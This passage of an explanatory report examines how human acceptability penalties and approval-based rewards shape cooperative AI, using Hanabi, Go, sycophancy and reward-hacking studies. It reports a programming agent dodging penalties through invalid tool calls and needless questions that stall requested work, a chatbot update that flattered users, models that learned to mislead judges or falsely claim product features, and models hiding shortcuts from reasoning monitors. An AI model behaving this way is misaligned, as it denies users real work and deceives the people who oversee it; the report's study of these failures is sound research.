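| Honor of Kings (Gao and colleagues) | Gains in the player's own goals, α = 2 | Overall preference rose from 2.65 to 3.95 and from 3.06 to 4.19 out of 5 | 4 to 5 percentage points of win rate, possibly chance | 30 people |
| Finding code to change (Sun and colleagues) | Penalties of 0.1 and 0.5 for poor questions, plus penalties for ignoring preferences | Sessions with only easy questions rose from 42.5% to 75.6%, and following preferences from 57.4% to 89.3% | Half a point of task score out of 100 | Simulated users |
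| Mathematics, programming and writing (Zeng and colleagues) | 0.01 × effort | 14% fewer replies in programming and 22% fewer in writing, no change in mathematics | 0.1 to 3.4 points of task score out of 100, possibly chance | Simulated users |
| Fetching household objects (*CollabBench*) | Up to 0.25 per step for good collaboration and 0.01 per message | Empathy ratings rose from 2.45 to 3.33 in one role and from 1.41 to 3.02 in the other | 9 to 13 more steps per game | Simulated partners and a language-model judge |
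| Virtual bakery, second study (Chang and colleagues) | Fairness with a weight of 0.30 against 0.70 for efficiency | Fairness regarding preferences rose from 3.71 to 5.14 out of 7, overall fairness only from 4.86 to 5.00 | 11% fewer cookies | 7 people |

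## When good moves look bad

An acceptability penalty discourages moves that people perceive as bad, including good moves that they misunderstand. Siu and colleagues illustrate this with a move in the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Move 37 of the second game was so unusual that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. According to *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), it proved decisive about a hundred moves later. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, says in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that the program estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose that move.

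A penalty on distance from human play would be large for a good move that people rarely make. If an agent always plays a move that the human model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000, the divergence is log 10,000, or 9.2, compared with 0.69 for a move that people choose half the time.

AlphaGo was Lee's opponent, so it didn't need his trust, and he would have gained if move 37 had been a mistake. A human partner who sees such a move shares the loss if it is a mistake, and has to decide on the next turn whether to keep relying on the AI. The AI's plan may also need the partner's help. If the partner tries to repair the supposed mistake instead, the team may never benefit from the move.

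### When training removes a good move

Suppose a move raises the final score by g points on average, and a human partner complains about it with probability q. Training removes the move when

g < λq

For example, suppose a move gains half a point but draws a complaint 60% of the time, and each complaint subtracts λ points. At λ = 1, the expected penalty is 0.6 points, so training removes the move. At λ = 0.5, the expected penalty is 0.3 points, so training keeps it. The break-even value of λ is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

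Discounting can lead the AI to reject moves whose benefits arrive late. With γ = 0.99, a gain of 0.7 points that arrives 20 turns later counts for only 0.57, so a penalty of 0.6 is enough to rule out the move.

The best argument for removing such moves is that lost trust can lower the real score. In self-play, the partner never loses trust, so g overstates the gain. If a person who objects to a move stops following the AI's hints, and the team loses k points as a result, the real gain is g − qk. In the example, the real gain is −0.1 points when k = 1, so a weight of 1 correctly removes the move, even for developers who care only about the score. When k = 0.2, the real gain is 0.38 points, and using the same weight means losing those points to avoid 0.6 complaints.

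A weight λ estimated from people's choices between partners measures only how much people dislike the behaviour, because the scores in those games already include any points lost through distrust. An agent that trains in self-play needs a weight of λ + k to account for both the dislike and the lost points.

The Hanabi experiments don't estimate k, which probably depends on how people interpret the move. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) cites behavioural experiments in which people generally kept relying on capable partners who made occasional mistakes, but quickly withdrew when they inferred deception or misaligned intent. A move that looks like an honest mistake may therefore do little harm, while one that suggests the AI is ignoring its partner, the main complaint about Other-Play, may do much more. The "questionable move" button records both kinds of move the same way.

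### Moves with a second meaning

Move 37 was good because of its effect on the board much later. In Hanabi, a move can also be good because of what the partner learns from it. Players share conventions that give a move a meaning beyond its direct effect, such as treating a hint as a request to play the card.

Fukushima and colleagues measure such inferences with the convention gap, which is the literal chance of failure minus the actual failure rate. Suppose hints have shown that a card is red or blue and between 2 and 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. The eight unseen cards that fit are one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5. Only the red 2 and the blue 4s are playable, so the literal chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If people's plays in such positions fail only 10% of the time, the gap is 52.5 percentage points.

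The researchers prove that over many games the gap approaches zero if the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content, the shuffle is fair and the player uses only what the game has shown. But a positive gap doesn't prove that the players share a convention, because a partner who prefers to hint at playable cards also produces one.

The off-belief agents in the table played with copies of themselves.

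| Players | Literal chance of failure | Actual failure rate | Convention gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | 16.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |

The higher-level agents make plays that look riskier than level 1's but fail less often. Level 4 was also among the agents people rated highest, so people can evidently like a partner whose plays often look risky.

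Fukushima and Puphal (2026) found in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* that three-quarters of the level 5 agent's gap comes from playing a card immediately after the partner has hinted at its colour. Going by the literal information, these plays should fail 41.1% of the time, but only 0.8% do, a gap of 40.3 points. People use the same convention about as successfully, with a gap of 40.9 points.

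People also use hints about one card to make their partner play another, which the agents rarely do. In a finesse, the partner responds to the hint by playing a card from an agreed position in their hand, although no hint has pointed to that card. The researchers found 193 cases in which a person played such a card right after a colour hint about a different one. At the literal chance of failure, 69.6%, about 134 of these plays would have failed, but only about 11 (5.7%) did. A second collection of 1,858 games from the same site showed a similar pattern.

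Successfully playing a card that no hint has pointed to depends on having the right partner. In the human pairs studied by Fukushima and colleagues, these plays failed 22.3% of the time, compared with the 68.5% expected from the literal meaning of the hints. When people played with AI partners, these plays failed 84.3% of the time, compared with an expected 72.2%. The two groups were made up of different people, and the human pairs came from a site whose community teaches conventions, so the AI partners may not explain the whole difference.

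### Signals that look like blunders

The H-Group, the community that publishes these conventions, uses both of Siu and colleagues' dominated moves as signals. Its *Level 10* describes the "Gentleman's Discard", in which a player discards a card they know is playable to tell a teammate that the teammate has the other copy.

In a two-player version, the red stack has reached 2 and the AI knows it holds a red 3. It sees that the human's newest card is the other red 3, which no hint has pointed to. The AI discards its own 3 and regains a hint token. The human concludes that a good partner would do this only if the human held the other copy, and plays it. The team scores the point one turn later and has an extra hint token, but it has used two turns on one card. H-Group therefore recommends the move only when it brings another benefit, such as delaying the loss of a valuable card.

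The rule against dominated moves penalises this discard as much as a real blunder. Basing the rule on common knowledge doesn't help, because both players know the AI's card was playable. H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* also includes a "Positional Misplay" for the end of the game. A player deliberately takes a strike by playing a useless card, using its position in the hand to show a teammate which of their own cards to play. A rule against playing cards known to be unplayable would penalise this too.

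A penalty on distance from human play can have the same problem, even if the human model was trained on experts' games. Fukushima and Puphal report that programs trained to imitate people reproduced the conventions that people share with the off-belief agents, but not those specific to people, such as the finesse. An agent that used a finesse correctly could therefore be penalised for playing unlike a human.

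Developers could wait for the partner's reply before applying the penalty, and cancel it if the partner plays the other red 3. In self-play, however, this would encourage private codes, so the partner should be a model of the people who will use the system. Beginners don't know about the Gentleman's Discard, so with them the move really is a blunder.

### The cost of removing conventions

Fukushima and Puphal estimated how much conventions contribute to the score by preventing the level 5 agent from using them. Two copies of the agent normally averaged 24.10 points. When the researchers stopped both copies from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the average fell to 22.07. The agents recovered part of the loss by playing many of these cards a turn later. When the researchers banned plays of cards for which hints had revealed only the colour, the score fell by 5.77 points.

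They also blocked the eight kinds of play that contributed most to the gap. The losses from blocking each one separately added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight at once lost 1.84. When one signal was unavailable, the agents could often use another. A penalty that wrongly removes a single convention may therefore do little harm, but one that discourages every risky-looking play could do much more.

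These figures are upper limits for agents trained under such a penalty, because the researchers didn't retrain the agent, and a retrained one might have found other ways to coordinate. The partners were also copies that understood every signal, and the conventions are worth less with a person who doesn't. H-Group's *Intro & Warning* tells new players that mistakes and misunderstandings often outweigh the benefits of "fancy tricks". Fukushima and colleagues studied a rule-based agent that treats its human partner's hints as signals to play or discard, and 15.4% of its plays failed. Failures were extremely rare for two other rule-based agents in the study, which played almost only cards that were certain to fit.

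There is more reason to keep unusual moves when the AI has knowledge its partner lacks. A team gains little from a superhuman player that makes only the moves a person would expect. People can also learn from unexpected moves. Fan Hui says that AlphaGo's style freed human players from tradition and let them think differently about Go. Google DeepMind quotes Lee Sedol as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, until one of its moves convinced him it was creative. An agent trained to avoid surprising people would give them fewer chances to change their minds.

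### Preparing the partner

Developers can try to make people less likely to object to a good move instead of removing it. If a briefing cuts the chance of a complaint from 60% to 20%, the expected penalty at λ = 1 falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so training would keep a move that gains half a point. But the complaint data must come from people who had the briefing. A model trained on complaints from people who didn't have it would still predict 60%, and training would remove the move.

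Human teams already prepare new partners this way. H-Group's *The Beginner's Guide* asks newcomers to spend an hour learning the basic conventions before they join a game. A briefing on an AI partner could be much shorter if it covered only the moves people most often misunderstand.

There is some evidence that advance information helps people judge when to rely on an AI. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to guess from personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone, and the other four saw predictions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. One of these four groups saw only the predictions, and each of the other three also saw either the AI's overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar people.

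Any information about the AI's performance improved people's decisions. Information specific to each prediction also helped them recognise when to trust the AI, and showing its accuracy for similar people seemed to work slightly better than showing its confidence. This is encouraging because the information was deliberately misleading for half of the AI's eight mistakes. However, the experiment tested whether people can spot an AI's bad advice, and accepting a strange but good move may be harder. Participants also learned the right answer after every decision, whereas a Hanabi player may never find out whether an odd discard helped.

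Explaining each move can also make people defer too much to the AI. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment with 752 people in which showing an AI's reasoning, briefly or at length, made people trust it and agree with it more. But they made less use of relevant information that only they had. Explanations can therefore reduce complaints about bad moves as well as good ones. In Hanabi, the human sees the AI's cards and the AI doesn't, so a human who defers too readily wastes information the team needs. The rules also forbid explanations during a game, so the AI would have to give them between games.

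People may also come to understand a partner through practice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) observed learning effects among 23 people who teamed up with AI agents in a question-answering tournament. The tournament's four rounds were held in sessions of about two hours, too short to show how trust develops over weeks. Participants in the 241-person Hanabi experiment played only four games with each agent, so their complaints are close to first impressions. A penalty based on those complaints could permanently remove moves that people would accept by their twentieth game.

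An AI could introduce such moves gradually. According to H-Group's *Learning Path*, experienced members use only basic strategies with newcomers and add others after a few games. The AI would start with a high acceptability weight and lower it as the person gains experience, much like the robot that built trust at the first sites it searched.

### Switching between agreement and help

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, propose using two models. One is trained to agree with people on questions where they feel confident, and the other to be right where they feel unsure. Their model of human behaviour assumes that confident people always keep their own answer. Unsure people follow the AI with probability r, which is 1 minus the share of confident cases in which the AI disagreed with them. On the unsure cases,

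team accuracy = r × AI's accuracy + (1 − r) × person's accuracy

Suppose the AI is right in 80% of these cases and the person in 50%. If the AI disagrees with the person in 10% of the confident cases, r is 0.9 and the team is right 77% of the time. If it disagrees in 40%, r is 0.6 and the team is right 68% of the time. Each additional percentage point of disagreement lowers the team's accuracy by 0.3 points, because the AI is 30 points more accurate than the person. This gap acts as a weight on acceptability that comes from the team payoff itself, and it grows as the AI becomes more useful.

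The researchers prove that a single model faces an increasingly bad trade-off. As it approaches the model that agrees best with people, each further gain in agreement costs more and more performance on the unsure cases, without limit, as long as the two aims keep pulling the model in opposite directions. They also give a minimum for how much two models reduce the loss compared with the best single one:

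reduction in loss ≥ (2α − 1) × μ × p(1 − p) × D² / 2

Here α is how often confident people are right, p is the share of cases where they are confident, D is the distance between the two models' parameters, and μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when people are confident half the time, but only 0.09 when they are confident 90% of the time. If confident people are right only half the time, the guaranteed benefit is zero. The proof assumes loss functions with a single minimum, so the result is only a guide for neural networks.

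In use, the system can't see how confident the person is, so it shows the more confident model's answer. The researchers prove that this works almost as well as knowing the person's confidence if two conditions hold. The models must estimate their own reliability accurately, and the agreeing model must be the more confident one whenever the person is confident.

They tested the system on photographs of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse. They simulated the human decisions from 4,644 labels that people had given to 500 images. The simulated people were right 65.1% of the time on their own.

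| AI | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to help where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for the team's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching by model confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The model trained only to agree made the team less accurate than people working alone, so removing every surprise may hurt the team. Switching between models improved on the best single model by about 4 points. Part of that gain may come from having two networks, because the researchers stopped training each model early to leave room for human contributions. The switching system was 7.5 points more accurate without its simulated partner, so the simulated people often rejected good advice.

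The model of behaviour also leaves out cases like move 37. In it, confident people never change their minds, so correcting them can only reduce trust. Real people sometimes accept a correction, and an AI that always agrees with them when they're confident will never correct their most stubborn mistakes.

A Hanabi agent could use the same idea by switching between two policies, one that follows familiar conventions when its partner clearly expects a particular move, and one that otherwise chooses the move with the highest expected score. This is harder than switching between image classifiers, because each image is a separate question and the person makes the final decision. In Hanabi, the agent's move takes effect immediately and changes the rest of the game, so one policy can ruin a plan that the other has started. Developers would need to train each policy to continue from positions the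 other has reached.

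## When poor work looks good

An acceptability penalty can also lead to the opposite mistake, favouring poor work that people perceive as good. A partner's opinion is a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers train on instead of the one that matters. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

### How a good proxy selects a bad option

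Suppose a programming agent responds to bug reports in one of three ways. Quality and the user's rating both run from 1 to 10, and all the numbers are invented.

| Response | Share before training | Quality | User's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial fix | 60% | 5 | 5 |
| Thorough fix | 39.9% | 8 | 7 |
| Hiding the error message | 0.1% | 1 | 9 |

Users give the highest rating to hiding the error message because the problem seems to vanish at once. Before training, the agent does this once in a thousand sessions, so it hardly affects the correlation between rating and quality, which is 0.98. A developer who checked that correlation would conclude that ratings are an excellent substitute for quality, but an agent that maximises ratings will always hide the message.

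Training moves the agent there gradually. In the model of training that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the new share of each response is

new share ∝ old share × e^(β × reward)

where β is the strength of optimisation. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) With the user's rating as the reward, the agent changes as follows. Drift is the KL divergence of the trained policy from the starting one.

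| β | Drift | Average rating | Average quality | Sessions that hide the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 12% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 1.8 | 88% |

Quality improves at first because thorough fixes replace partial ones. It then collapses while the rating keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the rating won't see the collapse.

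An objective team payoff gives some protection. Suppose developers can measure quality directly and use it as the payoff, and the acceptability penalty is 10 minus the rating. A thorough fix then scores 8 − 3λ and hiding the message scores 1 − λ, so hiding the message scores higher only if λ is above 3.5. The protection disappears if the payoff also comes from the user's opinion. Hanabi has a score that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but for much office work the only available measure of success is whether somebody was satisfied.

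Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured the same rise and fall in a small language model. They trained it on the scores of one reward model and tracked its progress with a second that was held out of training. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of comparisons. With a standard training method called GRPO, the held-out score peaked at 1.27 points above the starting model, then fell with further training. At the peak, the training score had risen by 2.80.

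The usual remedy is to limit how far the agent may drift from its starting policy. In the bug example, a limit of about 1 would keep quality close to its best. But developers have to know where to set the limit, and Wang and colleagues found that the held-out score peaked at drifts between 27 and 45, depending on the training method. They could not have located these peaks without that score. A limit also blocks both useful and harmful changes, and it does not fix the faulty reward.

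Their own method treats the training scores as uncertain and looks for the policy that would fall least short of whichever policy turned out to be best. It adds a bonus for responses that score well but that the agent rarely gives, which keeps the agent from relying on one kind of answer. It reached a held-out score of 1.43, against 0.79 for a more cautious method that guards against the lowest plausible score. But the held-out score came from another reward model, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have preferred the result.

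Developers could also keep preferences out of training and apply them afterwards. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives conditions under which this works at least as well as including them in training, for systems that predict yes-or-no outcomes. A game-playing agent could learn to predict points and complaints separately and combine them with λ only when it chooses a move. Developers could then correct a bad λ without retraining. The problem with proxies would remain, because choosing the move with the best predicted reactions still favours moves whose reactions the agent predicts too favourably.

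### Avoiding the judged act

An agent can escape a penalty by not doing what people judge. Cursor trains Composer, its programming agent, on the reactions of real users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two ways Composer learned to avoid bad rewards.

Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. The developers originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example never brought a negative reward. The developers fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data and counting them as failures.

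Composer's other trick was to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which was harder to spot because it looked like good manners. Part of the reward came from Composer's edits to the code. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 30% chance of being kept has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so Composer does better by asking a question, even if the user has already explained everything. The same is true of any edit with less than a 50% chance of being kept.

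Cursor deliberately gave its autocomplete program a similar rule, because users hadn't asked for its suggestions. Composer's users have asked for work, so a response without an edit delays them. If the penalty for a needless question is c, the agent should attempt the edit when 2p − 1 > −c, where p is the chance of success. With c = 0.6, it attempts any edit with more than a 20% chance of success. The penalty should apply only to needless questions, or the agent will guess when a request is ambiguous.

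Jackson and colleagues noticed the problem because they monitored how often Composer edited code, and the rate was dropping steeply. They changed the reward to stop the decline but don't give the new formula.

Counting the tasks an agent avoids takes little effort and can reverse a conclusion about whether training helped. In an invented example, an agent made edits for 90 of every 100 requests before training, and users kept 63 of those edits, or 70%. After training, it makes 60 edits and users keep 51, or 85%. Users keep a larger share of the edits, but they get 12 fewer useful edits per 100 requests.

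For the same reason, Composer's published results are hard to interpret. In a comparison with real users, the new version's edits survived 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. Both figures could improve if an agent left more of the difficult edits undone. Cursor's account shows that tracking avoided work can expose the problem, but it does not report how much more useful work users got after the fix.

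### Pleasing the judge

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to flatter people and agree with them when it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it got into ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

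The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the effect of the new reward.

Adding a term to a weighted sum can make a worse reply score higher than a better one, even if the other weights stay the same. Suppose the main signal gives 6 points to an honest correction and 4 to a flattering reply, while user ratings give them 5 and 8. If w is the weight on the ratings, the correction scores 6 + 5w and the flattering reply scores 4 + 8w. The flattering reply scores higher once w is above two-thirds.

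OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. Those trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had also rewarded, so they were unlikely to reveal that the ratings had become misleading. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.

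OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even if user trials look good. These checks are not part of the training reward. They are a sensible response to the failure, but OpenAI published its account within days, too soon to show how well the new process works.

Shapira and colleagues explain why training on ratings can make sycophancy worse. Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with it 20% of the time. Agreement earns a reward of 1.5 and a correction earns 1. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5β), so the model agrees 40% of the time at β = 2 and 65% at β = 4. The formula already limits how far the model can drift from the starting model, and a stricter limit, meaning a smaller β, reduces the increase but doesn't prevent it.

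To measure how often rewards favor agreement over correction, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

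They also suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because people whose questions reflect a misconception will tend to approve of answers that reflect it too. If they're right, this is a problem for collaborative AI, because the person who judges the AI is nearly always the one working with it.

Their remedy has the same form as an acceptability penalty, but it subtracts reward for agreeing with a false belief:

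corrected reward = reward − λ × [1 if the reply agrees with the false belief, otherwise 0]

The smallest λ that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀))

where m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over replies that agree and m₀ is the same average over replies that correct the user. In the example, λ comes to 0.5, exactly the unfair advantage of agreement, and the model goes back to agreeing 20% of the time. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy when a program picked the best of several replies. The penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and an agent can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

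People don't simply reward flattery without limit. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one language model four sets of instructions and compared the resulting assistants. The "objective" assistant was to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one had no special instructions, and two were to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. All four knew about the same amount, with 53 to 54% correct on a general knowledge test. They differed a great deal when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer:

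| Assistant | Correct answers under pressure |
|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of these assistants. They gave the objective assistant the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction on a five-point scale, while the assistant without special instructions averaged 4.41. The two sycophantic assistants did no better than the one without instructions, perhaps because that one was already quite agreeable.

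In another study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with the assistant's feedback. People with the objective assistant added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 in the other three groups, but the final emails were about equally good in all four groups.

These results don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy figures come from trivia questions and the ratings from discussions of opinion. The instructions also changed the assistants' tone along with their willingness to disagree, so participants may have disliked the objective assistant's manner more than its judgment. If so, a developer could train an assistant to disagree more politely without losing anything. But an acceptability penalty based on these ratings would push an agent away from behaving like the assistant that best withstood pressure.

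In other studies, people either preferred a sycophantic assistant or failed to notice one. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, 2025), novices solved complex problems with a chatbot that either confirmed or corrected their misconceptions. They improved significantly only with the chatbot that corrected them, yet they rated both equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% didn't notice any sycophancy.

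### Misleading the judge

Besides flattering the judge, an agent can learn to make wrong answers look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs, using rewards that imitated human approval. For each story question, the model picked one of two answers and argued for it. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgments.

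After training, people approved of the models' work more often, but the work was hardly more correct:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong work that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, earlier ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
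| Programming, the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first case, people did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence from the stories. The models' programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for.

The study became a standard citation for the danger of training on approval, but later work found serious faults in it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, so the model in training usually had no way to find the right answer. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could only score arguments on whether they sounded convincing.

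They repeated the training for one of the three cases, general preferences, using a newer model that could read the full stories and reason before answering. They also showed the stories to the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, it learned little, though it didn't get worse as its reward rose.

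Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The original figures are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary training leads agents to mislead, but better evidence of what happens when neither the agent nor the judge has the information to tell whether the work is correct. Human partners often lack that information, for example when they ask an agent for help with unfamiliar code.

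Replacing the human judge with a language model doesn't solve this. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the stronger judges rejected fewer than 5% of correct answers when they could read a transcript of the arguments, and most of their mistakes came from approving wrong answers. A second model acted as a critic, which helps a judge only if the critic finds real flaws and doesn't invent any. Critics wrongly endorsed 7 to 20% of the answers.

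An agent can also hide a fault from the people who monitor it. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can read this reasoning to look for shortcuts. But penalizing a model when its reasoning mentions a shortcut can teach it to leave out the mention and still take the shortcut.

If developers penalise a cooperative AI partner for admitting mistakes when it explains its moves between games, they will probably get fewer admissions and learn less about its mistakes. They can instead penalise the mistakes that they detect without its explanations.

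### Judging after the outcome is known

People are easier to mislead about what will happen than about what has happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this to design a different kind of feedback in *RLHS*. Their main example is a shopping chatbot. A customer who needs, say, 8K resolution chooses from three televisions whose features only the chatbot can see. If the customer rates the chat as soon as it ends, the chatbot can earn a good rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution.

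The researchers defined the true benefit to the customer as follows:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

Training the chatbot on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction, while the true benefit fell below zero. In hindsight feedback, a language model simulates the customer's decision and its result, and the rater learns what happened before giving a rating. The chatbot's claims can still influence what the customer buys, but they can't change what the rater learns about the product.

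Language models gave all the ratings during training. The researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants gave one rating right after the chat and another after learning whether the product met their needs.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
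|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers returning the product | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are nearly the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to choose the honest chatbot. The difference in the other three rows is far too large to be due to chance. This is the best evidence for any remedy in this area, because it comes from real people and includes a measure of benefit that doesn't depend on their opinion. But a shopping trip involves one decision with a clear result, and Liang and colleagues expect that tasks with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

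Hindsight could also help with good moves that look bad. A Hanabi player could review the AI's moves after the game with all the cards face up, and withdraw complaints about moves that turned out to make sense. The player would see, for example, that the AI discarded a playable card to signal something about the player's own hand. Luck can distort these reviews because reckless plays sometimes succeed. Developers would need to use many games or also show the player the odds.

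Later reactions can't fully replace immediate ones. If an agent makes its human partner anxious for an hour and the team then wins, the hour was still unpleasant, and the acceptability penalty is meant to count that. Developers could use immediate reactions to judge how the agent treats its partner and later ones to judge whether its work was good.

### Measuring whether partners rely on each other

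Scores and ratings can both be good even when an AI isn't cooperating with its partner. The Honor of Kings agent that followed its partner around collected reward for successes the player might have had alone. A team can also score well because the person quietly does the work of a useless partner.

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) propose counting how often one partner's action makes the other's possible. They describe each action by its preconditions (the facts that must be true before it) and its effects (the facts it makes true). Two actions by different players are interdependent if an effect of one meets a precondition of the other. In the cooking game Overcooked, for example, one player puts an onion on the counter, which makes it possible for the other to pick it up.

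Such a pair counts as constructive if the object ends up contributing to the goal and isn't just passed back and forth. The onion has to reach a soup, for example, and the exchange doesn't count if the other player puts the onion back and the first player picks it up again.

The researchers tested four agents that earlier work had presented as good at teaming with strangers. Thirty-six students took part, five of them in a pilot. In one kitchen, a wall separates the players, so they have to pass ingredients to each other. In the other, either player can make soup alone. The table gives averages for teams of one person and one agent. An offer counts as ignored when the person does something that would let the agent continue the work, such as leaving an onion within reach, and the agent doesn't act on it.

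| Agent | Task reward, cooperation optional | Constructive pairs | Offers ignored | Task reward, cooperation required | Constructive pairs | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

The task reward correlated 0.81 with the number of constructive pairs when players had to cooperate, but only 0.19 when they could work alone. A developer can therefore judge cooperation from the score only in games that require it, and cooperation is optional in most real work.

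Some of the ignored offers may not have been offers, because people also put onions down for other reasons. A low count also isn't always a fault, since two cooks who each make their own soup may be working efficiently and happily. Participants weren't asked how they felt about their partners. The count is most useful alongside such ratings, because if people complain that an agent ignores them, the share of offers it ignores can show whether they are right.

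Biswas and colleagues also tried the measure as a reward:

R = task reward + 0.3 × constructive pairs

The researchers trained three of the agents with and without the added term, for 5 million steps each. With the term, constructive pairs increased throughout training, and the task reward stayed about the same. Without it, constructive pairs hardly increased. The researchers call these experiments preliminary and did not test the new agents with people.

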